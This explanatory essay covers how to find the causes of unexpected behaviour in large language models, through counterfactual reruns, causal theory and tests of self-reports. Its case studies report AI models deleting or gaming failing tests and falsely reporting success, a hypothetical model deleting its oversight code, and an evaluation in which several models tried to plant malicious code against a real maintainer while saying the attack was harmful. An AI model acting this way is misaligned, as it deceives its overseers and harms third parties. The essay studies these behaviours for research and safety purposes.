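# Explaining Unexpected Behaviour in Large Language Models: Why It Is Hard and What It Would Take

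## Unexpected behaviour and the four questions it raises

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do coding assistants that edit files and run commands on a programmer's machine. Unexpected behaviour is an output or action that the developer or the user did not intend and would not have predicted. It can be trivial, such as a reply in the wrong language, or alarming, such as switching off a safeguard or reporting work that the model never did. An incident is one recorded episode of unexpected behaviour, together with its transcript and setting.

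Unexpected behaviour in a language model is usually easier to notice than to explain. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer whose coding assistant ran into failing tests and "just casually deleted my test file" instead of fixing the bug. The cause of such behaviour is hard to identify, partly because no programmer wrote it into the software, and partly because "why did it do that?" is several questions.

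### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", "Paris" would get nearly all of the probability, and words such as "a" or "located" would get a little. Software then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this for every token in the reply.

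The drawing step is sampling, and it is the main reason that one prompt can give different replies. A setting, the temperature, controls how much chance enters. The model assigns each token *i* a score *z_i*, and at temperature *T* the token's probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If only two tokens were in play, with scores of 2 and 1, the first would win 73% of draws at a temperature of 1 and 88% at a temperature of 0.5. At temperature 0 the software simply takes the top-scoring token every time.

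Even then, repeated runs can differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that one model produced 80 different texts when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 runs agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to place Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order changed with the number of requests the server was handling. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, after which the texts diverge because every token becomes input for the next. When the researchers kept the order constant, all 1,000 runs were identical. An incident on an ordinary server is therefore one of many possible outcomes, and a rerun may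 not reproduce it even when nothing seems to have changed.

A language model turns incoming text into output probabilities through a series of layers, often dozens of them. Each layer transforms a list of numbers for every position in the text and passes it on. The numbers computed at a given layer and position are the model's activations, and they change with every new text. Its parameters, or weights, set the strength of the connections inside the network and stay fixed from one prompt to the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how successive layers arrive at more abstract patterns, using the example of image models, where early layers may detect edges and deeper ones combine them into faces.

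Many current models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A model produces this text token by token, like any other text. The chain of thought then becomes part of the input for the answer, so it can change the answer.

An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model only writes text, so to run a program's tests it writes a tool call, a line in an agreed format that names the command. Ordinary software detects the line, runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A command that deletes a file takes about as many tokens to write as one that lists it.

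### What training does

Large models have billions or even trillions of parameters, and nobody knows how to choose them by hand. Developers start with random values and let training adjust them. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares the developers to a gardener watching a tomato plant grow.

Most of the adjusting happens in pretraining. The developers feed the model snippets from an enormous collection of text, and the model predicts the next token. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct token slightly more likely. Trillions of repetitions produce a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

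Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant gives helpful replies. Reinforcement learning needs no example replies because the model makes its own attempts, which people or programs score. The algorithm then makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely. The score is often based on human preferences for conversation, while for mathematics and code it can come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. A solution that passes the tests by a trick is reinforced as much as one that solves the problem properly, unless the check detects the trick.

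### Why the source code holds no answer

When a file vanishes in ordinary software, a programmer can search the source code for the line that deletes files and work back through the conditions that lead to it. A language model's source code is short and contains no such line. In *microgpt*, the AI researcher Karpathy fits the full algorithm for training and running a small model of the ChatGPT type into 200 lines of Python, and describes everything else as mere efficiency. None of those lines deals with failing tests or with what a user would object to. How a model handles these depends on its parameters, which are set during training. The companies that build the largest models have the same difficulty. Anthropic, which makes Claude, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies its models learn "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

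A model's developers can print out every parameter and record every activation for a given prompt, which is more than neuroscientists can get from a brain. But "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation", as Quanta Magazine puts it, and they give little help in predicting the response to a new prompt. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) argues that a whole model could in principle be written as a single giant function, but that this complete description would be useless on its own for explaining what the network did in a specific context. An explanation has to identify the parts that mattered and show how they worked together to produce the result.

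### Four meanings of "why"

In 1963 the biologist Niko Tinbergen divided the question of why an animal behaves as it does into four: what function the behaviour serves, how it evolved, what mechanism in the animal causes it, and how it develops during the animal's life. According to *Intelligence as Computation* (2024), he held that a full understanding needs all four answers. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a group of computational, behavioural and cognitive scientists announced a field of "machine behaviour" in 2019, with ethology as one of its models. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) restates Tinbergen's questions for AI. The question about development, for instance, becomes one about training data and methods, and the question about evolution becomes one about the incentives that shaped the dominant models.

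Those incentives do little to explain why a particular assistant deleted a particular file. For a single incident, a slightly different set of four questions is more useful: what in the context triggered the behaviour, what computation inside the model produced it, what in training led to that computation, and what disposition (a stable tendency across many situations) the behaviour reflects.

In a hypothetical case, a programmer tells a coding assistant to get all the tests passing before a release. One test, which checks how a shop's software calculates refunds, keeps failing. The assistant rewrites the refund code twice without success. Then it deletes the test, runs the remaining ones and reports that everything passes.

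Possible triggers include the wording of the request, the permission to delete files, and the two failures already in the transcript. Guesses about triggers are often wrong, so they need testing. Zhong and colleagues tested some in a case similar to the invented one. They altered the tests in standard coding benchmarks so that no program could both follow the written specification and pass, told the models to put the specification first, and counted every pass as cheating. On a set of short programming problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time whether or not the prompt included the words "pass all tests", a plausible trigger. Under a stricter prompt, which told the model to stop and explain any flawed test, the rate fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

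Several triggers can also act together. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that?*, studied a model that was supposed to polish a funding email but often disclosed the company's part in mass surveillance instead. Removing the ethically charged material cut the disclosures from 65% of runs to 35%, and only removing several factors at once brought them near zero.

The answer about computation describes what happened in the model between the last test failure and the delete command. Perhaps activations in the middle layers represented the test as the last obstacle to a clean result, and this raised the probability of the tokens in the delete command. Or perhaps they represented the test as obsolete and something the programmer would want removed. The prompt, the command and the cheerful report could be identical in both cases.

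Even if investigators found the "obstacle" computation, they would still not know where it came from. The developers might have used reinforcement learning on coding tasks with a score for passing tests, and some attempts might have earned the score by removing tests without the automatic check catching it. Naomi Saphra, a researcher interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), separates *how* a model works from *why* it works that way, and warns against inferring the second from the first. Saphra gives the example of image classifiers, some of which develop neurons that respond strongly to a single class of image, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers prevented these neurons from forming during training, even though the neurons look necessary.

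Disposition concerns what the assistant would do in other situations. A single deletion could come from a broad tendency to make the visible measure of success look good, in which case the assistant might also hide an error message or pad a report, or from a much narrower habit of clearing away files that block a command. Even a well-documented tendency can depend heavily on the kind of task. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated on 76% of impossible tasks drawn from real software projects but on 2.9% of those drawn from short programming puzzles, even though the tests had been altered in the same kind of way. People often describe a disposition in terms of goals, as a "motive", though that vocabulary may not suit language models.

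All four answers about the refund test can be true together. The request and the earlier failures made a deletion likely that afternoon. A computation that marked the test as an obstacle turned that input into the command to delete it. Training with a careless scoring rule had produced that computation, and the same tendency would show up in other tasks. A programmer who blames the prompt and an engineer who blames the scoring rule can therefore both be right, because they are answering different questions. Explanations compete when they answer the same question, such as whether the model treated the test as an obstacle or as an obsolete leftover. The four answers also point to different repairs, since the programmer can reword a request in a minute, but only the developer can change the training.

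### Mistakes and knowing violations

The choice between "obstacle" and "obsolete leftover" matters most for deciding what to do next. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating incidents, describes a hypothetical AI company whose model deletes the code that monitors its actions. If the model was confused, perhaps trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If the model was deliberately escaping oversight, it will find a way around the filter, so the company needs stronger and more expensive measures.

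The essay takes its terms from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which lists misalignment and mistakes as separate areas of risk. A harmful action is a mistake if the system caused the harm without realising it, and misalignment if the system knew the action violated the user's intent and took it anyway. On a modest reading, "knew" means that when the model acted, its processing contained the information that the user would object, which need not imply consciousness.

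If the assistant mistook the refund test for a leftover, a sentence in the prompt about which files matter would probably fix the problem. If it registered the programmer's wishes and deleted the test anyway, it could respond to a ban on deletions by writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected number. Zhong and colleagues found that making the test files read-only stopped real models from editing tests but did not eliminate such tricks. Giving models the option to flag the task for a human and quit cut GPT-5's cheating on one set of tasks from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The models had been told explicitly not to modify the tests, so ignorance of the rule is unlikely to explain why some did. Cheating rates alone still cannot establish what a model registered about the user's wishes when it acted.

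Alarming behaviour often turns out to have an innocent cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten such cases. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 received search results containing fake defamatory claims about Anthropic and made up different results in their place, which looked like deception on Anthropic's behalf. Anthropic's investigation found that the model had treated the planted text as a prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material a model reads), which training had taught it to ignore. The ten cases were selected by people arguing for careful investigation, so they show that innocent causes are common enough to check for, but not how common they are.

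Some incidents are hard to classify even after a long investigation. *Model Incrimination*, a research paper on the same problem, traces shortcuts by the model Kimi K2 Thinking to a real disposition towards less effort, which rules out a simple slip. The investigators found no sign that the model thought it was acting against the user's wishes, but weaknesses in their tests left them unsure. Misclassifying an incident does harm either way. A developer who treats a knowing violation as a mistake will install a filter that the model can get around, and each false accusation of scheming against a confused model makes the next genuine warning harder to believe.

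## What a causal explanation of one output must show

A transcript of the refund incident would show two failed rewrites followed by a deletion. That order is consistent with the failures causing the deletion, but the programmer's request and the permission to delete files also came before the deletion. Calling the failures a cause makes a claim about what the assistant would have done without them, which a transcript does not record.

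### Changing one thing

On the interventionist account of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward has worked out in detail, a factor explains an outcome if changing the factor would change the outcome. The change must not affect the outcome by any other route. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates this with a barometer. A low reading often comes before a storm because low air pressure produces both, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause a storm, so the reading does not explain the storm.

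Pushing a barometer's needle is an intervention because it disconnects the needle from the air pressure that normally moves it. Woodward's definition also requires that the change affect the outcome only through the factor being tested. Giving patients a pill fails this condition if they recover because they expect it to work and the drug itself does nothing. The decision to make the change must not depend on anything that affects the outcome separately. If an experimenter checked the air pressure before setting the needle, the misleading correlation would return. Finally, the other causes of the outcome must stay the same.

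With a language model, an investigator can copy the transcript up to the moment before the deletion, remove the two failures and let the model continue. This is a counterfactual rerun, a new run from the same point with one thing changed. The edit can violate Woodward's conditions because it also shortens the transcript, and the length might itself affect the model's behaviour, much as the patients' expectations affected their recovery.

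Omissions can be causes on the interventionist account. A gardener who fails to water a plant causes its death, since watering would have saved it. On theories that require a physical process running from cause to effect, the gardener does not cause the death. The interventionist account is more useful for repairing an assistant, because if a line in the prompt about leaving tests alone would have prevented the deletion, the absence of that line counts as a cause.

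Critics object that the account is circular, because an intervention is itself a kind of cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry accepts that the account cannot reduce causation to anything non-causal, but argues that the circularity is harmless. To test whether the failures caused the deletion, an investigator needs to know what else the edit affected, and can know that without already knowing whether the failures caused the deletion.

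### Why this rather than that

When Willie Sutton was asked why he robbed banks, he answered "because that's where the money is". The questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing them, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. Besch and Gerstenberg, in *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’*, use this exchange to show that why-questions usually contain an unstated alternative, or foil.

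Whether a cause explains an event can depend on which alternative the event is compared with. *Making a Difference*, by the philosopher Peter Lipton, gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, but not why it struck India rather than another country with the same drought. A failure to store food might explain that. Lipton proposes that a good answer cites a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the case where the event did not happen.

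We can contrast the assistant's deletion of the refund test with several alternatives, or foils. The two failed rewrites may explain why the assistant deleted the test rather than trying to fix the code again. They do less to explain why it deleted the test rather than telling the programmer about the problem, since repeated failure is also a good reason to ask for help. It deleted this test rather than another because the others were passing.

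People are fairly good at working out which foil, or alternative, a questioner has in mind. Besch and Gerstenberg gave 200 people short scenarios with questions such as "Why did Sally open the window?", which could mean Sally rather than Frank, opening it rather than leaving it shut, or opening it rather than turning on the air conditioning. One group chose the intended foil, and another judged what could have happened instead. The second group's judgements accounted for 67% of the variation in the first group's choices. When language models did both tasks, the figure was 37% for GPT-5.2 and 3% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. A question to a model about its own behaviour should therefore state the foil.

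Lipton also observes that comparing two cases is a substitute for comparing one case with itself as it might have been, which nobody can do. A doctor who wants to know why Smith fell ill must compare Smith with Jones, who stayed healthy but also differs in many other ways. With a language model, an investigator can get much closer to the ideal comparison by restoring the same weights and text and changing a single line.

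Some questions about why a model did one thing rather than another have no informative answer. If six of ten runs from the same transcript end in a deletion, those six differ from the other four almost entirely because of random sampling.

### Necessity and sufficiency

The same prompt can lead to different outputs, so a claim about what would have happened has to be a claim about probabilities. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) studies two such probabilities, which Pearl had defined earlier.

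When a factor was present and the behaviour occurred, the probability of necessity is the probability that the behaviour would not have occurred without the factor. When the factor was absent and the behaviour did not occur, the probability of sufficiency is the probability that adding the factor would have produced the behaviour.

Reruns do not measure either quantity directly, but they do limit them. Let p1 be the rate of the behaviour with the factor and p0 the rate without it. Suppose that the investigator decides at random which runs include the factor, so that its presence has no connection with anything else that affects the behaviour. Then Tian and Pearl prove that

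max(0, (p1 − p0) / p1) ≤ necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − p0) / p1)

max(0, (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0)) ≤ sufficiency ≤ min(1, p1 / (1 − p0))

In an invented example, the assistant deletes the refund test in 60% of runs that include the two failures and in 15% of runs without them, so p1 = 0.60 and p0 = 0.15. The probability of necessity is then between 0.45/0.60 = 0.75 and 1. The upper bound is 1 because the formula for it gives 0.85/0.60, which is more than 1. The probability of sufficiency is between 0.45/0.85, about 0.53, and 0.60/0.85, about 0.71.

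The ranges are needed because each run either includes the failures or does not, so nobody sees what the same run would have done in the other condition. The investigator knows that 60 of every 100 runs would delete the test with the failures present and 15 would delete it with the failures absent, but not how many would delete it in both conditions. The table shows the smallest and largest possible overlap.

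| What the assistant would do | Most overlap | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the test with or without the failures | 15 | 0 |
| Delete it only with the failures | 45 | 60 |
| Delete it only without the failures | 0 | 15 |
| Keep it in both conditions | 40 | 25 |

In both columns, 60 runs delete the test when the failures are present. If the failures had been absent, 45 of these runs would have kept the test in the column with the most overlap, and all 60 in the column with the least. The failures were therefore necessary for at least three quarters of these deletions, and possibly all of them. Both columns also have 85 runs that keep the test when the failures are absent. Adding the failures would have led between 45 and 60 of those runs (53% to 71%) to delete it.

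If the failures can cause deletions but never prevent them, the lower figures are exact. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It is doubtful here, because two failures might sometimes lead the assistant to stop and ask for help when it would otherwise have deleted the test.

A factor can be entirely necessary but hardly sufficient. Suppose the assistant deletes the test in 2% of runs when it has permission to delete files, and never when it lacks permission. The formulas then give a necessity of exactly 1 and a sufficiency of exactly 0.02. Tian and Pearl associate necessity with the specific event and sufficiency with a general tendency, and think that an adequate explanation should account for both. Someone investigating one incident will usually ask about necessity, but a developer who wants to know whether failing tests will cause trouble in other sessions also needs sufficiency.

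Courts have often used a version of this arithmetic, holding an exposure responsible for a disease when it more than doubles the risk. Without confounding, a doubled risk makes necessity at least 0.5, which matches the legal standard of "more probable than not". The invented failures quadruple the rate of deletion, which gives the lower limit of 0.75.

### When removing a cause changes nothing

*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) describes two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. If either match alone would burn down the whole forest, the fire is overdetermined. Removing one match changes nothing, so neither arsonist counts as a cause under a simple test of what would have happened otherwise. If the fire needs both matches, removing either one prevents it, and both arsonists count as causes under the same test.

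Halpern and Pearl count each match as a cause in both versions. Leaving out some technical detail, their definition of an actual cause has three parts:

- The candidate cause and the outcome both occurred.
- Under some setting of the other factors, changing the candidate would have changed the outcome. With the candidate left in place, that setting must not disturb the outcome.
- The candidate contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a match while sneezing does not qualify, because dropping the match is enough.

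When either match alone would burn down the forest, we can consider the case in which the other arsonist stayed at home. Whether the forest burns then depends on the remaining match. The restriction in the second part of the definition matters when one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. For example, if the assistant deleted the refund test an hour before a clean-up script would have removed it, the assistant is still the cause of the deletion.

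Suppose either the demand for a clean release or the two failures would be enough to make the assistant delete the test. Removing only one of them and rerunning the episode does not change the deletion rate, so an investigator who tests one factor at a time will dismiss both. The investigator has to remove the demand and then test whether the failures make a difference. The surveillance disclosures in Aditya and Gerson's study were partly like this, as no single removal stopped them. Full testing soon requires many runs, because ten factors that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations.

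Even for a single factor, equal rates do not prove that the factor never matters. If p1 and p0 are both 0.60, necessity can be anything from 0 to 0.67, because the factor might cause deletions in some runs and prevent as many in others.

The problem also affects research on what happens inside a network. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that the standard methods, which change a component and watch the output, systematically miss components when several independently produce the same effect.

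Mueller raises a second difficulty, which is that an explanation told as a chain of steps can be false even when each step depends on the one before it. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the boulder did not save the hiker's life. Coding agents can produce the same pattern. An assistant tries to delete a write-protected file, fails, changes the file's permissions and succeeds. The deletion depended on the change of permissions, which depended on the protection, but without the protection the first attempt would have succeeded. An investigator therefore has to test directly whether the final outcome depends on the first step.

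Whether something counts as a cause also depends on which variables the investigator includes in the causal model. Halpern and Pearl note that oxygen cannot be a cause of a fire in a model that treats its presence as given, though it might well be one in a study of fires on Mount Everest. They regard this as an advantage because people can then argue about which description of the situation is better.

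### From a rate to a single run

More than three thousand women sued Pfizer in 2014, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, report that they lost. The court found no adequate proof that the drug could cause diabetes at doses of 10 to 40 milligrams. It was willing to consider the claim for 80 milligrams, but found no proof that Lipitor had caused the disease in the two women whose cases it examined closely.

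In the case of an individual patient, we know that she took the drug and developed diabetes. The only uncertainty is whether the drug caused the diabetes. *Probability of Root Cause* (2026) gives the similar example of diet, which can cause high blood pressure in a population without being the cause in a particular person. Some people would have developed high blood pressure on any diet.

The refund incident has the same structure. The run included the failures and ended with the model deleting the test. The model might have deleted the test anyway, or only because of the failures, and the transcript would look the same in both cases. More reruns would measure the 60% and the 15% more precisely, but even a million would leave the probability that the failures were necessary somewhere between 0.75 and 1.

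Dawid and Musio show that observing further variables can also narrow the range, although it cannot in general remove the ambiguity. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses incomplete knowledge of how the variables affect one another to narrow the range.

Tian and Pearl construct an example in which the range narrows to a single value. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients given a drug die, against 14 of every 1,000 without it. The trial alone shows only that necessity is at least 0.125. When patients choose for themselves whether to take the drug, 2 of every 1,000 users die and 28 of every 1,000 non-users. In a group of 1,000 users and 1,000 non-users, the trial implies that 28 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The non-users who died already account for all 28, so both of the users who died would have survived without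 it, and necessity is 1.

Tian and Pearl chose the numbers to illustrate the point, and real data will rarely be so clear-cut. The equivalent for a language model would be to combine randomised reruns with logs of ordinary use.

### Holding the chance element fixed

A language model's sampling step is software, so it seems possible to repeat the original run with the same random draws and only the failures removed. This is impossible in a drug trial, where nobody can return a patient to the same state and try again.

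Changing a word in a model's output and rerunning the model from there shows a possible reply, but not necessarily the one it would have given on that occasion, because the rerun uses fresh random draws. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that names blue as its favourite colour and adds that it is the colour of the sea. When someone changes "blue" to "purple" and lets the model continue with fresh draws, it thanks the user for asking. With the original randomness held fixed, the model instead adds that purple is the colour of lavender.

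Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at every token. Reusing the random seed, the number that starts the generator's sequence, is not enough, because an edit that changes the number of tokens can give later tokens different random numbers.

The token probabilities do not determine what "the same luck" means. Suppose the deletion depended on one choice between two tokens, which the software made by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. With the failures present, any number below 0.60 leads to a deletion. Without them, the software could delete when the number is below 0.15 or when it is above 0.85. Both rules give a deletion rate of 15%. Under the first rule, a quarter of the original deletions would have happened anyway, so necessity is 0.75. Under the second, none would have, so necessity is 1. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual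 Generation From Language Models*, make the general point that two causal models can give the same predictions for every intervention but different answers about what would have happened in a particular case.

Both teams settle the matter by adopting a specific rule, the Gumbel-max trick. The software adds a separate random number *u_i* to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. At a temperature of 1,

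chosen token = the *i* that maximises z_i + u_i

If the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, each token wins exactly as often as in ordinary sampling. An investigator can then keep every *u_i*, change the text and see which token wins. If nobody recorded the random numbers, Ravfogel and colleagues' method draws plausible values for them, given the tokens the model produced.

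The Gumbel rule favours what actually happened. Chatzi and colleagues give an example in which token A has a probability of 0.6, token B has 0.4, and the model picks A. If a change raises A to 0.7, the model is certain to pick A again. They consider this stability desirable because it keeps the two texts comparable. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that such token-level counterfactuals always raise the probability of the observed token. In the two-token version of the refund case, when the failures are removed, the model deletes the test in 15% of fresh reruns and 25% of replays with the original noise, so necessity is 0.75, the bottom of the range. Ravfogel and colleagues defend the rule because it is simple and has long been used in models of human choice, but they accept that other rules are possible.

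Their experiments also show how far a small change can spread. They took a version of GPT-2 edited with other researchers' method to place the Louvre in Rome, and replayed sentences about the museum with the noise held fixed. Only 54.6% of the replays moved the Louvre to Rome. Other details changed too. For example, a museum founded in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre became one founded in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian. In a long agent episode, the original and the replay would soon differ so much that reusing the same random number for the five-hundredth token would mean very little. For most incidents, the rates and the range for necessity are therefore more dependable than a single replay.

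### What to ask of an explanation

These difficulties lead to five requirements for an explanation of one output:

- It has counterfactual support, meaning rates of the behaviour with and without the proposed cause, from runs that differ as little as possible in other ways. Where causes may overlap, the runs also cover combinations.
- It states its contrast, both for the behaviour (deleting the test rather than reporting the problem) and for the cause (two failures rather than none, or rather than one).
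- It predicts what happens in new cases. If the failures explain the deletion, similar failures should raise the rate in a different project with a different test.
- It rules out rivals by finding a case where they predict different results. If the assistant took the test for an obsolete leftover, a note saying that the test is current should stop the deletions. If it treated the test as an obstacle, the note should matter much less. Rival accounts of a model's internal circuits need the same treatment.
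- It gives the part that remains unexplained, such as the 15% of runs that delete the test without any failures.

One objection is that a network with billions of parameters may have no short and true explanation for what it does. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls the contrary view explanatory optimism. The weak form holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system such as a language model, and the strong form holds that they can understand all of it. The paper leaves open whether either form is true, but accepts that if the weak form is false, attempts to explain neural networks to people will face insurmountable obstacles.

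Some evidence supports the objection. Mueller examined a small model that continues numbered lists. An earlier map of the relevant components included one for "next in the sequence" but did not show how it arose. Tracing its origins added components that respond to particular numbers, to commas and to lists, and even one that responds to citations. Mueller describes a trade-off between keeping a description short and including everything that helps explain the behaviour.

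The objection is much weaker against explanations of a specific contrast. The statement that two failures raise the rate of deletion from 15% to 60% is short, and it would be true however tangled the computation was. But a tangled computation may make new cases hard to predict. If hundreds of small influences combined to produce the deletion, failures that mattered in one project might make no difference in the next. Testing the explanation on new cases therefore also tests the objection. If no factor, alone or in combination, shifts the rate by more than a few points, or if the factors that do have no such effect in other projects, the investigator should report finding no short explanation.

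## Asking the model why it did something

The quickest way to get a candidate cause is to ask the model. A programmer who finds the refund test gone can type "Why did you delete it?" and get a fluent answer within seconds, perhaps that the test checked an outdated refund policy. This is a self-report, a model's answer to a question about its own reasons or beliefs.

The software adds the question to the end of the transcript and runs the model on the whole text, as it did to produce the deletion. The transcript contains the delete command but no record of the activations that led to it. The training data contain many examples of people giving reasons for what they did, so a likely continuation is a reason that fits the visible events. A different model given the same transcript could write much the same answer.

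Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, concludes that a model's answers about why it did something are not explanations. An explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, parameters or activations that produced the output. The model generates its answer in a further run, and if that run has no access to these facts, the answer cannot reflect them. Asking for the output and the explanation in a single prompt may make the two more consistent, but it does not ground the explanation any better. Sarkar calls these answers "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

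People also confidently give wrong reasons for what they do. In a well-known experiment from a 1977 review by psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody mentioned its position when asked why. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, cites a related finding that people can fail to notice when someone has swapped the outcome of their choice. A confabulation is a plausible explanation given without access to the real cause and without intent to deceive.

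Sarkar's argument depends on the claim that the second run has no access to the first, which is not quite true of language models. A mechanism called attention lets the computation at one position in the text draw on activations from earlier positions, as well as on the words themselves. Some information about what happened just before the delete command could therefore reach the answer, but experiments are needed to find out whether models use it.

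### Answers that leave out the cause

One way to test a self-report is to put a known influence into the prompt and see whether the model mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues biased prompts towards particular answers, for instance by arranging the worked examples so that the correct option was always A. The models chose the favoured answers more often, but their explanations gave other reasons and did not mention the bias.

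In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran the model Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint such as "Hint: A", so they knew when the hint had changed its answer. They then asked the model what it would answer if the hint were removed. It was right 96.4% of the time when the hint had made no difference, but only 10.3% of the time when the hint had changed its answer. It nearly always predicted that its answer would stay the same.

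In 2025 Anthropic found another kind of mismatch, between how Claude adds numbers and how it says it does. The researchers used an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others on the way to an output. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the sum while another works out the last digit exactly, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. It probably learned to explain arithmetic from text written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it. Both methods give 95, so a user couldn't tell from the conversation that the explanation was wrong.

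### When the answer and the action disagree

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has compared answers with actions in a much more serious case. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project. The maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model had been describing the people it targeted as "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines how much evidence it would have taken to stop the attack.

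Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces the transcript with a summary from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They corrected wording that presented real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications. Some were circumstantial, such as a note that the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise. In others, they stated outright that the attack would affect real people, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and that the attack would not help the model complete its task.

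The researchers used each edited summary in two ways. In some runs, they let Mythos 5 continue the task for up to 50 turns while a simulator without internet access made up the results of its commands. In others, they asked the model direct questions, such as whether the attack would harm a real person.

After about four clarifications, most of Mythos 5's answers described the attack as out of scope and harmful, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, meaning that it either prepared or attempted a harmful action. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

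Five other models (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. Its reasoning showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test, which may partly explain its restraint.

The size of the gap depended on which question the researchers asked. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch between answers and behaviour. An investigator who asked only that question would have found little wrong with GPT-5.5's self-reports.

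The answers also depended on when the researchers asked. In the runs with 16 clarifications, they questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. The longer the attack went on, the more often Mythos 5 said that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help with the task. New evidence does not seem to explain the change. The researchers used Opus 5 to assess the results of the commands. It judged that the results counted against a link between the maintainer and the test in 18 of the 25 runs, and in favour of a link in one.

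Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments for the claim that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They see this as a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue with the task.

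The answers about harm show that Mythos 5 could work out from the edited summary that a real person would be harmed. They do not prove that it knowingly violated its instructions, because it may not have worked this out when it acted. A direct question about harm makes harm the topic, whereas the task directs the model towards finding a hidden piece of text, and in many of the attacking runs the model never considered harm in its written reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may work better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks, but they did not have the information about Mythos 5's training needed to test this.

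### Evidence that some answers draw on internal states

The experiments so far show that self-reports can be wrong, but they leave open whether a correct one is ever more than a good guess. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets out four conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not be able to infer the state from its own earlier output. Finally, the model must in some way register the state before reporting it, and a tendency to say a particular word is not enough. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because its developers trained it to say so meets the first condition but not the second.

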